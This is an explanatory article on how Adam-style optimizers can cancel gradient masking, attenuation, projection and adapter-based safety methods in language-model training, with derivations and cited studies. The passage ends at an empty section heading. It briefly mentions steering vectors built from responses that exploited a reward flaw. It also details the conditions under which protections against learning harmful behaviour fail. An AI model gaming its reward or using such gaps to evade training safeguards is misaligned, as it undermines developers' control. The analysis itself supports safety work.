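# How adaptive optimizers change safety methods that rely on small or masked gradients

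## How Adam turns a gradient into a step, and which safety methods depend on gradient size

An optimizer is the rule by which a training program changes a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Developers of large language models mostly use Adam or a close relative of it. Adam is an adaptive optimizer, which means that it sets the size of each parameter's step from the recent size of that parameter's own gradients. (A gradient measures how fast the model's error changes as a parameter changes.)

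Several methods for making language models safer depend on gradient size. Some set chosen gradients to zero or remove the part that points in a protected direction. Others arrange the training so that the gradients for an unwanted behaviour are small. The designers of these methods expect the parameters to move less, or only in the permitted directions. This holds for plain gradient descent, where each step is proportional to the gradient, but it can fail badly with Adam.

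### From loss to step

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter. A slope of 0.01 means that a tiny increase in the parameter raises the loss by a hundredth of that increase. To lower the loss, the training program moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its slope.

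Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this in the plainest way. Write $\theta_t$ for a parameter after step $t$, $g_t$ for its gradient on the batch at that step, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

Half the gradient gives half the step, and a gradient of zero leaves the parameter where it was. Gradients from small batches are noisy, however, so practitioners often replace $g_t$ with a running average of recent gradients. This is SGD with momentum:

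$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t$$

The decay rate $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At the common value of 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Step size is still proportional to gradient size, so if every gradient is a hundred times smaller, every step is too.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a second running average, this time of squared gradients, and divided by its square root:

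$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is the first moment and $v$ the second moment, each with its own decay rate. Both averages start at zero and would be too close to zero early in training, so the versions with hats correct for this. The small constant $\epsilon$ is added in the denominator. Every parameter has its own $m$ and $v$, so the division differs between parameters. Kingma and Ba suggested $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, but Orvieto and Gower (2025) note in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* that $\beta_2 = 0.95$ is much more common for language models. $\beta_2$ determines how long old gradients stay in the denominator,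 which is about a thousand steps at 0.999 and about twenty at 0.95.

Most training runs also shrink the weights a little at each step, to keep them from growing large. The old way was to add a penalty on squared weights to the loss (L2 regularization), which adds a term $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient. Under plain SGD that is the same thing as shrinking the weights directly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that under Adam it is not, because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ along with everything else, and weights with large gradients hardly shrink. Their variant, AdamW, takes the shrinking out of the division. In the form now usual, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives with a typical $\lambda$ of 0.1 for language models, the update is

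$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

The last term is decoupled weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter's own version multiplied the decay by the learning-rate schedule but not by the base learning rate, so the same $\lambda$ may produce different amounts of decay in different codebases.

### One parameter, worked by hand

If a parameter has the same gradient $g$ at every step and there is no weight decay, Adam's bias-corrected averages are exactly $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so its step has size $\eta\,|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the step sizes are as follows.

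| Steady gradient | Step under plain SGD | Step under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $1.00 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $0.99 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $0.50 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-13}$ | $0.09 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Between the top two rows, the gradient and the SGD step both fall by a factor of 10,000, but the Adam step falls by only one per cent. Adam's step shrinks substantially only when the gradient is close to epsilon or smaller. It drops to half its full size at $10^{-8}$ and to about an eleventh at $10^{-9}$. Below epsilon, Adam behaves much like SGD with a very large learning rate.

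A safety method could in principle rely on epsilon by shrinking gradients until epsilon dominates the denominator of Adam's update. The reduction needed depends on the gradients' original size. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, found that $\sqrt{v}$ was at least ten times larger than epsilon in a model with 256 million parameters. A gradient ten times larger than epsilon still produces 91% of a full step. Making it a hundred times smaller would cut the step to about 9%, but the same reduction would shrink the step by only 1% for a gradient that began at $10^{-4}$. A developer who wants to rely on epsilon therefore has to measure the actual gradients, and measure them again whenever the batch size or loss scaling changes.

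Real gradients are not steady. Kingma and Ba call the ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ a signal-to-noise ratio. When a parameter's gradients keep changing sign they cancel in $m$ but not in $v$, and the step shrinks well below the learning rate. What Adam keeps, then, is information about how consistent a gradient is. What it throws away is absolute size, and Kingma and Ba show this in one line. Multiply all gradients by a constant $c$, and $\hat m$ grows by $c$ and $\hat v$ by $c^2$:

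$$\frac{c\,\hat m_t}{\sqrt{c^2\,\hat v_t}} = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$

They presented this as an advantage, and it is one for ordinary training, because the developer can guess a sensible learning rate without knowing the scale of the loss.

A constant scaling factor cancels only if it applies to all the past gradients that still contribute noticeably to $m$ and $v$. Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Why Adam Works Better with β1 = β2*. They rescale only the current gradient, hold the stored averages fixed, and check whether the step changes. The step changes in proportion to the gradient under SGD and stays the same under an optimizer that uses only the gradient's sign. Adam does not pass the test exactly. If a steady gradient becomes a hundred times smaller for one step, the equations with the default decay rates give a step about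 10% smaller, because the first moment shrinks while $v$ barely changes.

### What can distort an intervention

Momentum, weight decay, and division by the second moment can each make Adam's update differ from what a designer expects after modifying the gradient.

Adam's division changes the direction of the step as well as undoing changes in gradient size, as above. Suppose two parameters have steady gradients of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-6}$. SGD moves almost entirely along the first, while Adam moves both by nearly the same amount, so its joint step points about 45 degrees away from the gradient. In *Normalized Direction-Preserving Adam*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2017) identified this difference from SGD and proposed a single denominator for each neuron's vector of input weights, which preserves the direction of that vector's update. When a gradient is zero nearly all the time, Kingma and Ba's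 bound on the step rises above the learning rate. With the default decay rates, a gradient that arrives after a long run of zeros can produce a step of about 3.2 times the learning rate.

Momentum keeps a parameter moving after its gradient becomes zero. If a parameter has had a steady gradient for a long time and a mask then sets the gradient to zero, Adam's next step with the default decay rates is still 90% of full size. All the steps after masking, including that one, add up to about nine full steps. SGD with momentum behaves much the same way, so this distortion is not specific to adaptive optimizers. The leftover movement comes only from batches before the masked one, so whether it does harm depends on what those batches contained.

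Weight decay shrinks a parameter even if its gradient has always been zero. At a constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, AdamW removes one part in 100,000 of the weight per step, or about 10% over 10,000 steps. The older L2 penalty shrinks such a weight much faster. If a mask has covered the parameter since the start of training, the penalty is the only gradient that reaches Adam, which scales it up to a full-size step. A weight of 0.02 would lose 0.0001 on the first step, 500 times as much as with AdamW. These results follow from the update rules and need no experiment. Whether zeroing gradients freezes a parameter therefore depends on the optimizer's settings as well as the mask.

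Going back to SGD is difficult because it trains transformers, the architecture behind current language models, much less well than Adam does. Orvieto and Gower trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens and tuned each optimizer separately. Adam reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 21.86, against 53.62 for SGD with momentum. This gap also makes SGD an imperfect comparison for researchers studying how the optimizer affects a safety method. In the same experiments, Signum, which steps by the sign of the averaged gradient and ignores its size, reached 23.23. Discarding gradient size evidently does little harm on this kind of model, and may even help.

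Newer optimizers such as Lion and Muon also do not make step size proportional to gradient size. Lion sets each weight's step from the sign of a running average of gradients. Muon normalizes the update to each weight matrix as a whole, and its large-scale versions use Adam for the embeddings, output layer and normalization parameters.

### An early case from privacy research

Differential privacy researchers encountered the cancellation before most developers of the safety methods did. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example from the finished model. The standard training recipe computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, scaling it down if its length exceeds a constant $C$. It then adds random noise in proportion to $C$ and averages. The constant seems important because it caps the influence of every example.

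Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino (2020), in *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images*, showed that the clipping threshold $C$ does not affect Adam's step if it is smaller than the norm of every example's gradient. Clipping then shortens every gradient to length $C$, and the noise is also proportional to $C$, so the noisy average gradient is too. This makes $m$ proportional to $C$ and $v$ proportional to $C^2$, so $C$ cancels when Adam divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$. Under SGD, halving a $C$ this small would halve every step, just as halving the learning rate would.

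They tested this on image generators trained on handwritten digits, using the inception score, which rates how recognizable and varied the generated images are. Settings of $C = 0.1$ and $C = 1$ gave comparable scores at equal privacy, as the derivation predicts. Scores were systematically lower at $C = 100$. The derivation also predicts a drop of this kind, since a large $C$ leaves many gradients unclipped while the noise keeps growing. The experiment varied $C$ but not the optimizer, so the case against Adam in particular depends on the derivation, which is short and exact apart from epsilon.

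The privacy guarantee holds under Adam because it depends on the ratio of noise to clipping length, which the developer still controls. The safety methods below have no such guarantee, and they often depend on the size of the step itself.

### Five kinds of safety method

Gradient masking controls which parameters can learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by weights that depend on the type of data, so that, for example, text about a dangerous subject updates only a set-aside group of neurons, which the developer later deletes. They write that any gradient-based optimizer, "like SGD or Adam", can use the modified gradients. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, zero the gradients of the protected parameters before the optimizer runs. Both methods require that a parameter with a zero gradient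 doesn't move, and partial masks also require that step size be proportional to gradient size. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, reject the assumption of proportionality for Adam. Their method multiplies some gradients by 0 and others by 2, and they point out that Adam would cancel the resulting change in overall scale, so they compute $m$ from the modified gradient but $v$ from the unmodified one. This can be called a raw denominator, and the default, in which both use the modified gradient, a shared denominator.

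Projection removes the part of the gradient that lies along directions important to something the model should keep. It comes from continual learning, which aims to teach a model a new task without losing an old one, and a developer could also use it to protect refusals during fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' notation the modified gradient is $g - \alpha U U^\top g$, where the columns of $U$ span the protected directions and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the gradient removed along them. For example, $\alpha = 0.5$ removes half and $\alpha = 1$ removes all of it. The method assumes that the parameters' movement along $U$ shrinks by the same proportion, which Hu and colleagues call a "quiet assumption" of the field. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) makes this assumption openly. Its method projects the gradient before AdamW, and its discussion treats AdamW's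 coordinate-by-coordinate rescaling as a source of higher-order error. That seems to understate the error, because lowering the learning rate does not reduce the 45-degree turn in the example above.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge a model already has. It typically uses two losses, one on a forget set (the data whose influence should be removed) and one on a retain set (the data on which performance should be preserved), and the training program either adds their gradients or alternates between them. The designer weights the losses and expects the weights to determine how far each objective moves the parameters relative to the other, so scaling both losses by the same factor does no harm. Problems can arise when the forget and retain gradients differ in size and share the same $m$ and $v$, as in the set-up that *DualOptim+* (2026) contrasts with separate optimizer states for forgetting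 and retaining. Adam is widely used for unlearning, but according to *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025), the optimizer's role in making unlearning robust remained largely unexplored.

A steering vector is a vector that a developer adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The simplest kind requires no optimizer. For one of their comparison methods, Ward and colleagues took the difference between the average activations over responses that exploited a flaw in the reward and over responses that did not. Gradient size matters when someone trains the vector by gradient descent, or adds it while fine-tuning the model and removes it afterwards, a technique called preventative steering. Developers who use preventative steering hope that the vector already supplies the unwanted trait, so the loss does little to push the weights towards it. This requires the weights to receive a smaller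 gradient towards the trait and to move less as a result.

Quarantine adapters apply the same idea with more capacity. They are usually LoRA adapters, pairs of small trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. The adapter learns the unwanted behaviour during training, and the developer removes the adapter before deployment. In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter on the undesired trait, then freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns the real task, and finally discard the first. They say this reduces the optimization pressure to learn the trait. As evidence, the accompanying post of the same title reports that the task loss starts lower with the first adapter attached. A lower starting loss does not by itself show that the gradients are smaller, or that smaller gradients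 would change the weights less.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, had already argued for a forerunner of these adapters that if the model makes few errors on harmful data, the gradient will be small and the parameters will change very little. Their formula for the change, $\Delta\theta = -\eta\nabla L$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, is plain SGD, without Adam's division by $\sqrt{v}$. Under Adam, a smaller gradient does not mean a smaller parameter change if the gradients shrink by the same factor on all the training data (uniform attenuation). An adapter that has learned only the harmful behaviour should shrink them mainly on the harmful examples (selective attenuation). The benign examples then still contribute full-size gradients to $v$, so a good part of the protection may remain.

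## Predicting whether the optimizer will undo a method

Whether a smaller gradient slows learning under Adam depends on the other gradients the same parameter receives. A developer can usually work this out on paper before training using two averages per parameter.

### The calculation

Suppose the mix of gradients reaching a parameter stays the same for long enough that Adam's running averages settle. The first moment then sits around the mean gradient, $E[g]$, and the second around the mean squared gradient, $E[g^2]$. Leaving out epsilon and weight decay, the average steps are

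$$\text{SGD: } -\eta\,E[g] \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \approx -\eta\,\frac{E[g]}{\sqrt{E[g^2]}}$$

A method slows learning under Adam only if it lowers the ratio on the right. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrote Adam's update to separate its direction from its size:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \operatorname{sign}(m)\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + (v-m^2)/m^2}}$$

The fraction $(v-m^2)/m^2$ estimates the relative variance, which is the gradient's variance divided by its squared mean. It is zero for a perfectly steady gradient, hence the full-size steps in the earlier worked example. The procedure on paper is short:

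1. List the parameters whose gradients the method changes, and for each group the kinds of data that send it any gradient at all.
2. For each kind of data, write down whether the method scales the gradient, zeroes it, reverses it or rotates it.
3. Work out $E[g]$ and $\sqrt{E[g^2]}$ over all steps, with and without the method, and compare the ratios.
4. Check how many steps pass between arrivals of the data with the largest gradients. If that gap is longer than $1/(1-\beta_2)$, roughly the memory of $v$, the averages never settle and the formula is only a rough guide.

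All this assumes the default, a shared denominator. With a raw denominator, $v$ is the same size as it would be if the gradient were unmodified, so scaling a gradient by some factor scales the step by the same factor, as under SGD.

### Scaled, reversed and zeroed gradients

Uniform attenuation is the simplest case, because a constant factor cancels, as Kingma and Ba showed. *Unit Scaling* (2023) points out that the factor can differ from one parameter to the next, as long as each factor stays constant throughout training. Multiplying one layer's gradients by 0.01 throughout training therefore does almost nothing to protect that layer.

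Selective attenuation works much better. Suppose data A and data B appear in alternate batches and both give a parameter gradients of size 1, and a method cuts the gradients from B to 0.01. The root mean square falls from 1 to $\sqrt{(1 + 0.0001)/2} = 0.71$. Each A batch now contributes 1.41 full steps, and each B batch 0.014. SGD would cut B's contribution to 0.01, so most of the hundredfold reduction remains. If A and B share every batch, B supplies about 1% of the combined gradient and so about 1% of the step.

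The protection weakens as A becomes rare. With A in only 1% of batches and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the root mean square is about 0.1, and B's gradients of 0.01 produce steps a tenth of full size. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and A batches exactly 100 steps apart, B's steps grow from 4% of full size just after an A batch to 49% just before the next, because $v$ decays quickly between them. How much of the attenuation remains therefore depends on $\beta_2$, which few safety papers would treat as part of the method.

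Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, regard this effect as a problem. In *AdaTask*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) used RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, to train a small network on two synthetic regression tasks, one with coefficients about ten times larger than the other's. The shared parameters received a learning rate very close to the one the large task would have had alone, so the small task got small steps, as a safety method intends for harmful data. The large task also accounted for more than 80% of the squared updates on almost all shared parameters, but that is little evidence about the optimizer, because both tasks' gradients were divided by the same denominator and the ratio would be much the same under SGD.

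The calculation applies to each parameter separately, so an attenuation designed to be selective can be uniform for some weights. For example, some neurons may respond only to text about a dangerous subject. Benign data then give their weights no gradient to keep $v$ large, and every gradient they do receive is attenuated. How many such parameters a real model has is an open question, but they are the ones a developer would most like to keep from changing.

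Adam preserves gradient reversals. Changing the sign of $g$ does not change $g^2$, so $v$ stays the same and the step reverses exactly. If a method reverses a steady gradient on a quarter of the batches, the mean gradient halves while the root mean square stays the same, so the average step halves under both optimizers. A gradient that is both reversed and shrunk is more dangerous. If a developer adds a gentle push away from some behaviour, at a hundredth of the usual gradient size, to parameters that receive no other gradient, Adam will still take full-size steps away from that behaviour.

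If a parameter's gradient is zero from the start, Adam's $m$ and $v$ are both zero and the gradient step is $0/(0+\epsilon) = 0$. But a tiny, steady gradient can still produce a nearly full-size step. Multiplying gradients by 0.0001 instead of 0 makes little difference under SGD, but under Adam it can allow a parameter to learn normally when it would otherwise not learn at all.

### Masks that let some steps through

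Many masks are neither constant nor complete. A classifier that labels dangerous text may miss some of it, for example, and the missed text then reaches parameters that the mask should protect. Take a parameter that receives a gradient $g$, always with the same sign, on a random fraction $p$ of steps, and zero otherwise. Its mean gradient is $pg$ and its mean squared gradient is $pg^2$, so Adam's average step is

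$$\eta\,\frac{p\,|g|}{\sqrt{p\,g^2}} = \eta\,\sqrt{p}$$

Balles and Hennig's form gives the same answer, since the relative variance is $(1-p)/p$. SGD's average step falls to $p$ times its unmasked size. If the mask catches 99% of the dangerous batches, so that $p = 0.01$, SGD moves the parameter at 1% of the original rate and Adam at 10%.

The same pattern arises naturally from word frequencies. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output weights for a rare token receive a sizeable gradient mainly when that token appears. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) derives an upper bound on the mean squared gradient of those weights, with a leading term proportional to the token's frequency. Adam divides by the square root of the mean squared gradient, so the bound on this divisor grows with the square root of frequency. This is consistent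 with the $\sqrt{p}$ rule but does not prove it, because it is only an upper bound.

The square-root rule holds only when the average gap between gradients, $1/p$, is short compared with the memory of $v$. At $p = 0.01$ the gap is 100 steps, which is short compared with the memory of about 1,000 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ but longer than the 20 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.95$. When the gaps are very long, $v$ has almost vanished by the time each gradient arrives, and the gradient has a fixed total effect, which momentum spreads over later steps. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, that total is about 32 full steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and about 6 at $\beta_2 = 0.95$. For evenly spaced gradients at $p = 0.01$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the average step is therefore about 6% of full size, compared with 10% under the square-root rule and 1% under SGD.

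The rule also applies only if the parameter receives no other gradients. If other data keep $v$ large, the leaked gradients are a small part of the mean, and their contribution falls roughly in proportion to $p$.

Small gradients between the large ones cause a different problem. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, studied it in the output layer of a language model, where each token has a score called a logit. When a rare token appears, it gets a large gradient that raises its logit. On every other step it gets a tiny gradient that lowers it. Under SGD the two balance when the predicted probability matches the token's true frequency. Under RMSProp, $v$ is largest just after the token appears and then decays, so the optimizer scales up the tiny downward gradients more and more as the gap goes on. Kar measures the gap against the memory of $v$:

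$$\kappa = N(1-\beta_2)$$

where $N$ is the mean number of steps between appearances. For evenly spaced appearances and long gaps, the predicted probability settles at $\kappa / \big(2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)\big)$ of the true frequency. That is 77% at $\kappa = 1$, 22% at $\kappa = 5$ and 3% at $\kappa = 10$. A lower learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally.

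The bias is larger when tokens arrive at random. In a simulated vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, Kar found that tokens near $\kappa = 5$ ended up at about 3% of their true frequency under RMSProp, compared with the 22% the formula predicts. The formula worked well only for $\kappa$ below about 1. Adding momentum changed little, and SGD came within about 4% of the true frequencies on average, so the bias comes from the division by $\sqrt{v}$.

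The same reasoning should apply to safety training, although nobody appears to have tested this. If examples that teach a model to refuse produce a gradient for a parameter only once every 100 steps, and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $\kappa$ is 5. Small opposing gradients from the other data would then have an effect far out of proportion to their size. A developer can reduce $\kappa$ by including the refusal examples more often or by raising $\beta_2$.

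### Loss weights

Many methods weight a loss with a coefficient. Under SGD, the coefficient acts as a separate learning rate for that loss. Under Adam, a constant coefficient cancels for any parameter that gets gradients only from that loss, as any other uniform scaling would. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) derives this for networks with a shared trunk and a separate output head for each task. The paper also reports a test on a toy network with two heads, in which one loss was multiplied by 10 and the other was shrunk. With the trunk frozen, the scaling changed SGD's updates to the heads, while Adam's updates matched those of the unscaled run. When the trunk was trained too, the scaled and unscaled Adam runs drifted apart, because both losses send gradients to the trunk and the coefficients change each loss's share of the total.

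When losses compete, the coefficient still matters under Adam, but its effect is less gradual than under SGD. Suppose two losses give a parameter steady gradients of $+1$ and $-1$, and the second has a coefficient of 0.9. The sum is 0.1, so SGD takes a step a tenth as large as it would with the first loss alone. Adam takes a full-size step in the first loss's direction. If the coefficient is 1.1, Adam takes a full-size step the other way. The coefficient determines which loss sets the direction and where the two finally balance, but it has much less influence on how fast the parameter gets there.

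Separate optimizer states for the two losses remove even that control over the balance. In the toy network, Elich and colleagues found that using one Adam optimizer per task made the updates to every parameter, including those in the trunk, independent of the loss scale. Yang and colleagues proposed separate states so that a task with large gradients would no longer slow down the others. In a method that relies on selective attenuation, separate states would undo the protection, because Adam would normalize the attenuated gradients by their own $v$. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) also notes that Adam cancels gradient scaling, and it scales each task's learning rate instead. Adam doesn't cancel learning-rate scaling, so a safety method with separate optimizers could use it too.

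### What the arithmetic leaves out

Gradient noise is the largest omission, and it often helps the safety method. Suppose a parameter's gradient averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1 from batch to batch. Adam's average step is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71% of full size. Multiplying the gradient by 0.01 in code shrinks the mean and the noise together, so the step stays at 71%. If an attached adapter instead lowers the mean to 0.01 because the model already fits the data, but the noise stays the same, the average step falls to 1%. Adam fully cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient only when the noise shrinks in proportion to the mean. The noise should be measured for steering vectors and quarantine adapters, since an adapter that fits the data well may reduce both.

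The calculations also assume a fixed gradient, while real gradients change as the parameters move. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues showed that if a gradient's size changes slowly, by a small relative amount $\delta$ per step, the step differs from full size by a fraction of about $(\tau_2 - \tau_1)\,\delta$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the memory lengths of $m$ and $v$ in steps. A gradient that shrinks by 0.01% per step gives steps about 10% too small with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but only about 0.1% too small with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ removes the effect to first order. A parameter with a small gradient may also already be close to its best value, in which case full-size steps reach that value quickly and further steps bring no improvement.

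Epsilon matters for very small gradients. But Orvieto and Gower found that they could make it extremely small without affecting their language models, so a developer shouldn't count on it to protect a method.

Gradient clipping can make a comparison between SGD and Adam misleading. Most language-model training uses global norm clipping, which scales down the whole gradient if its length exceeds a threshold, usually before the optimizer runs. With a threshold of 1, gradients of length 50 and length 5 are both scaled to length 1. Clipping therefore cancels a uniform tenfold attenuation applied before it, even under plain SGD, and the comparison would show no difference whether or not Adam would undo the attenuation itself. Masking a large part of the gradient also shortens the whole gradient, so clipping shrinks the remaining part less on masked batches than on others.

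A learning-rate schedule scales the steps of both optimizers equally, so it doesn't change the ratios. It does affect the total movement if the intervention is active for only part of training. For example, a mask applied during the last tenth of a run, when the learning rate is close to zero, blocks very little movement under either optimizer.

### When the second moment is out of date

The predictions so far assume that the intervention has been in place long enough for $v$ to adjust. When a method switches on or off during training, $v$ lags behind, and the predictions are temporarily wrong in both directions.

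Suppose a parameter has had steady gradients of size 1, and a method suddenly makes them a hundred times smaller. Adam's first moment adjusts within a few dozen steps, but with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the second moment takes thousands. The parameter's step is about 1.7% of its original size after 1,000 steps, 12% after 5,000 and 71% after 9,200. In a short experiment, a uniform attenuation can therefore look successful even though Adam will eventually cancel it. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the step recovers to about 71% of its original size after 180 steps.

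The opposite failure follows a sudden rise in gradients. If they jump from 0.01 to 1, $v$ is at first far too small, and Adam's steps are too large. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the equations give a step size that peaks at 6.6 times full size about 12 steps after the jump and is still about three times full size after 100 steps. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the peak is only 1.1 times full size.

Researchers have studied this failure as a cause of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) calls it the "stuck-in-the-past" scenario and tracks it with the square root of the average of $g^2/v$ over a layer's parameters. This quantity is close to 1 when $v$ is up to date and much larger when $v$ is too small. In models trained to match images with text, 28 of 30 loss spikes came one to eight steps after the quantity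 spiked in the layer that first turns image patches into vectors. The other layers tested did not show this relationship. Dividing the learning rate by the quantity whenever it exceeded 1 removed the instability. A developer could log the same quantity for the parameters that a safety method touches, which takes little extra compute because the optimizer already stores $v$.

A loss spike can also develop without any change in the data. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows this on the quadratic loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. As the gradients shrink during training, so does $v$, which makes the effective learning rate $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ grow until the steps overshoot the minimum. The gradients then start to rise, but $v$ keeps falling because their squares are still below the average stored in $v$. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the instability began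 at step 782, but $v$ did not start rising until step 845. With both decay rates much lower ($\beta_1 = 0.6$, $\beta_2 = 0.5$), $v$ kept up with the gradients and the loss only oscillated. In a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent.

None of these experiments involved a safety method, but one that keeps gradients small for a long time also makes $v$ small. If a developer then stops attenuating the gradients and continues training, the first full-size gradients will produce oversized steps in the parameters the method was protecting. Resetting $m$ and $v$ at that point and briefly warming up the learning rate should avoid this.

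### Predictions by type of change

The table gives average steps relative to those taken without the method. Its values apply when the denominator is shared, gradients are well above epsilon and there is no clipping. The factor $c$ is between 0 and 1.

| Change to the gradient | Effect under SGD | Effect under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled by $c$ on all data | Step scaled by $c$ | None |
| Scaled by $c$ on some data, while other data often give the same parameter large gradients | Those data's contribution scaled by $c$ | Nearly the same as under SGD |
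| Reversed | Step reversed | Step reversed |
| Reversed and scaled by $c$ on all data | Small reversed step | Full-size reversed step |
| Zero throughout | No gradient step | No gradient step |
| Steady, but zero except on a random fraction $p$ of steps | Step scaled by $p$ | Step scaled by about $\sqrt{p}$, if $1/p$ is well below $1/(1-\beta_2)$ |
| Rotated to remove a protected direction | No movement along that direction | Some movement along it can return |
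| Constant loss weight, one loss on the parameter | Step scaled by the weight | None |
| Constant loss weight, competing losses | That loss's pull scaled by the weight | Balance shifts, but step size is not proportional |
| Sudden drop during training | Smaller steps at once | Smaller steps at first, then a return towards full size |
| Sudden rise during training | Larger steps at once, in proportion | Steps above full size until $v$ catches up |

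## Masking gradients so that chosen parameters do not learn from chosen data

Adam takes no gradient step for a parameter whose gradient has been zero since the start of training. But masking methods usually zero a parameter's gradient on only some batches, and Adam's running averages keep moving the parameter on the masked batches. Whether this is a safety problem depends on which data the movement comes from, which depends on where in the training code the developer applies the mask.

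### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024 as a change to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by passing error signals backwards through the network. The model makes its predictions as usual, but during the backward pass the training program multiplies each signal by a weight that the developer has chosen for that connection and kind of data. A weight of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 blocks it, and a negative weight reverses its sign.

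The code is short. If a layer's output is $a$, the program passes on

$$x = \text{mask}\cdot a + (1-\text{mask})\cdot\text{detach}(a)$$

where "detach" keeps a value but cuts its gradient. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the prediction does not change, but only the first term carries a gradient back.

Cloud and colleagues used gradient masking to remove knowledge from a transformer with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The forget set was the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees or woods. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and trained the whole model from scratch. On words typical of the forget set, they multiplied the gradients for the original neurons in those layers by a reduced or negative weight, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. They then deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the model very briefly on 64 stories from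 outside the forget set to repair the damage.

When all the forget stories were labelled, leaving them out of training (data filtering) resisted retraining best. If some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, although the model performed worse on the retain set. Gradient routing's advantage is surprising at first, because an unlabelled forget story trains every parameter as normal under both methods.

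Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which routing labelled data creates neurons that are useful for the whole topic. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled text about the topic and reduce the model's errors there, leaving little for the other parameters to learn. In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activations, and the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension afterwards included Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 virology tokens, deleted the target neurons, and then retrained on a little general text and two virology examples. The loss ended 0.18 higher than before on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text, and excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the gap. A rival design with separate modules for forget and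 retain data showed no absorption. Only one of its modules per layer is active at a time, so the forget module can't reduce errors on unlabelled text.

These masks act on individual tokens. With a fifth of the stories in the forget set, a batch of 80 would nearly always contain stories from both inside and outside it. A fully masked token adds nothing to the summed gradient, and therefore nothing to $m$ or $v$, but the parameter still receives a gradient from the rest of the batch, so steps with a zero gradient hardly ever occur.

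Most of the paper's models used Adam or AdamW. The exception, an image classifier, used SGD with momentum. Routing also separated the features for two groups of classes in that model, but it made the classifier considerably less accurate. Localization therefore doesn't seem to require Adam's division, though the task and architecture also differed.

### Selective Gradient Masking

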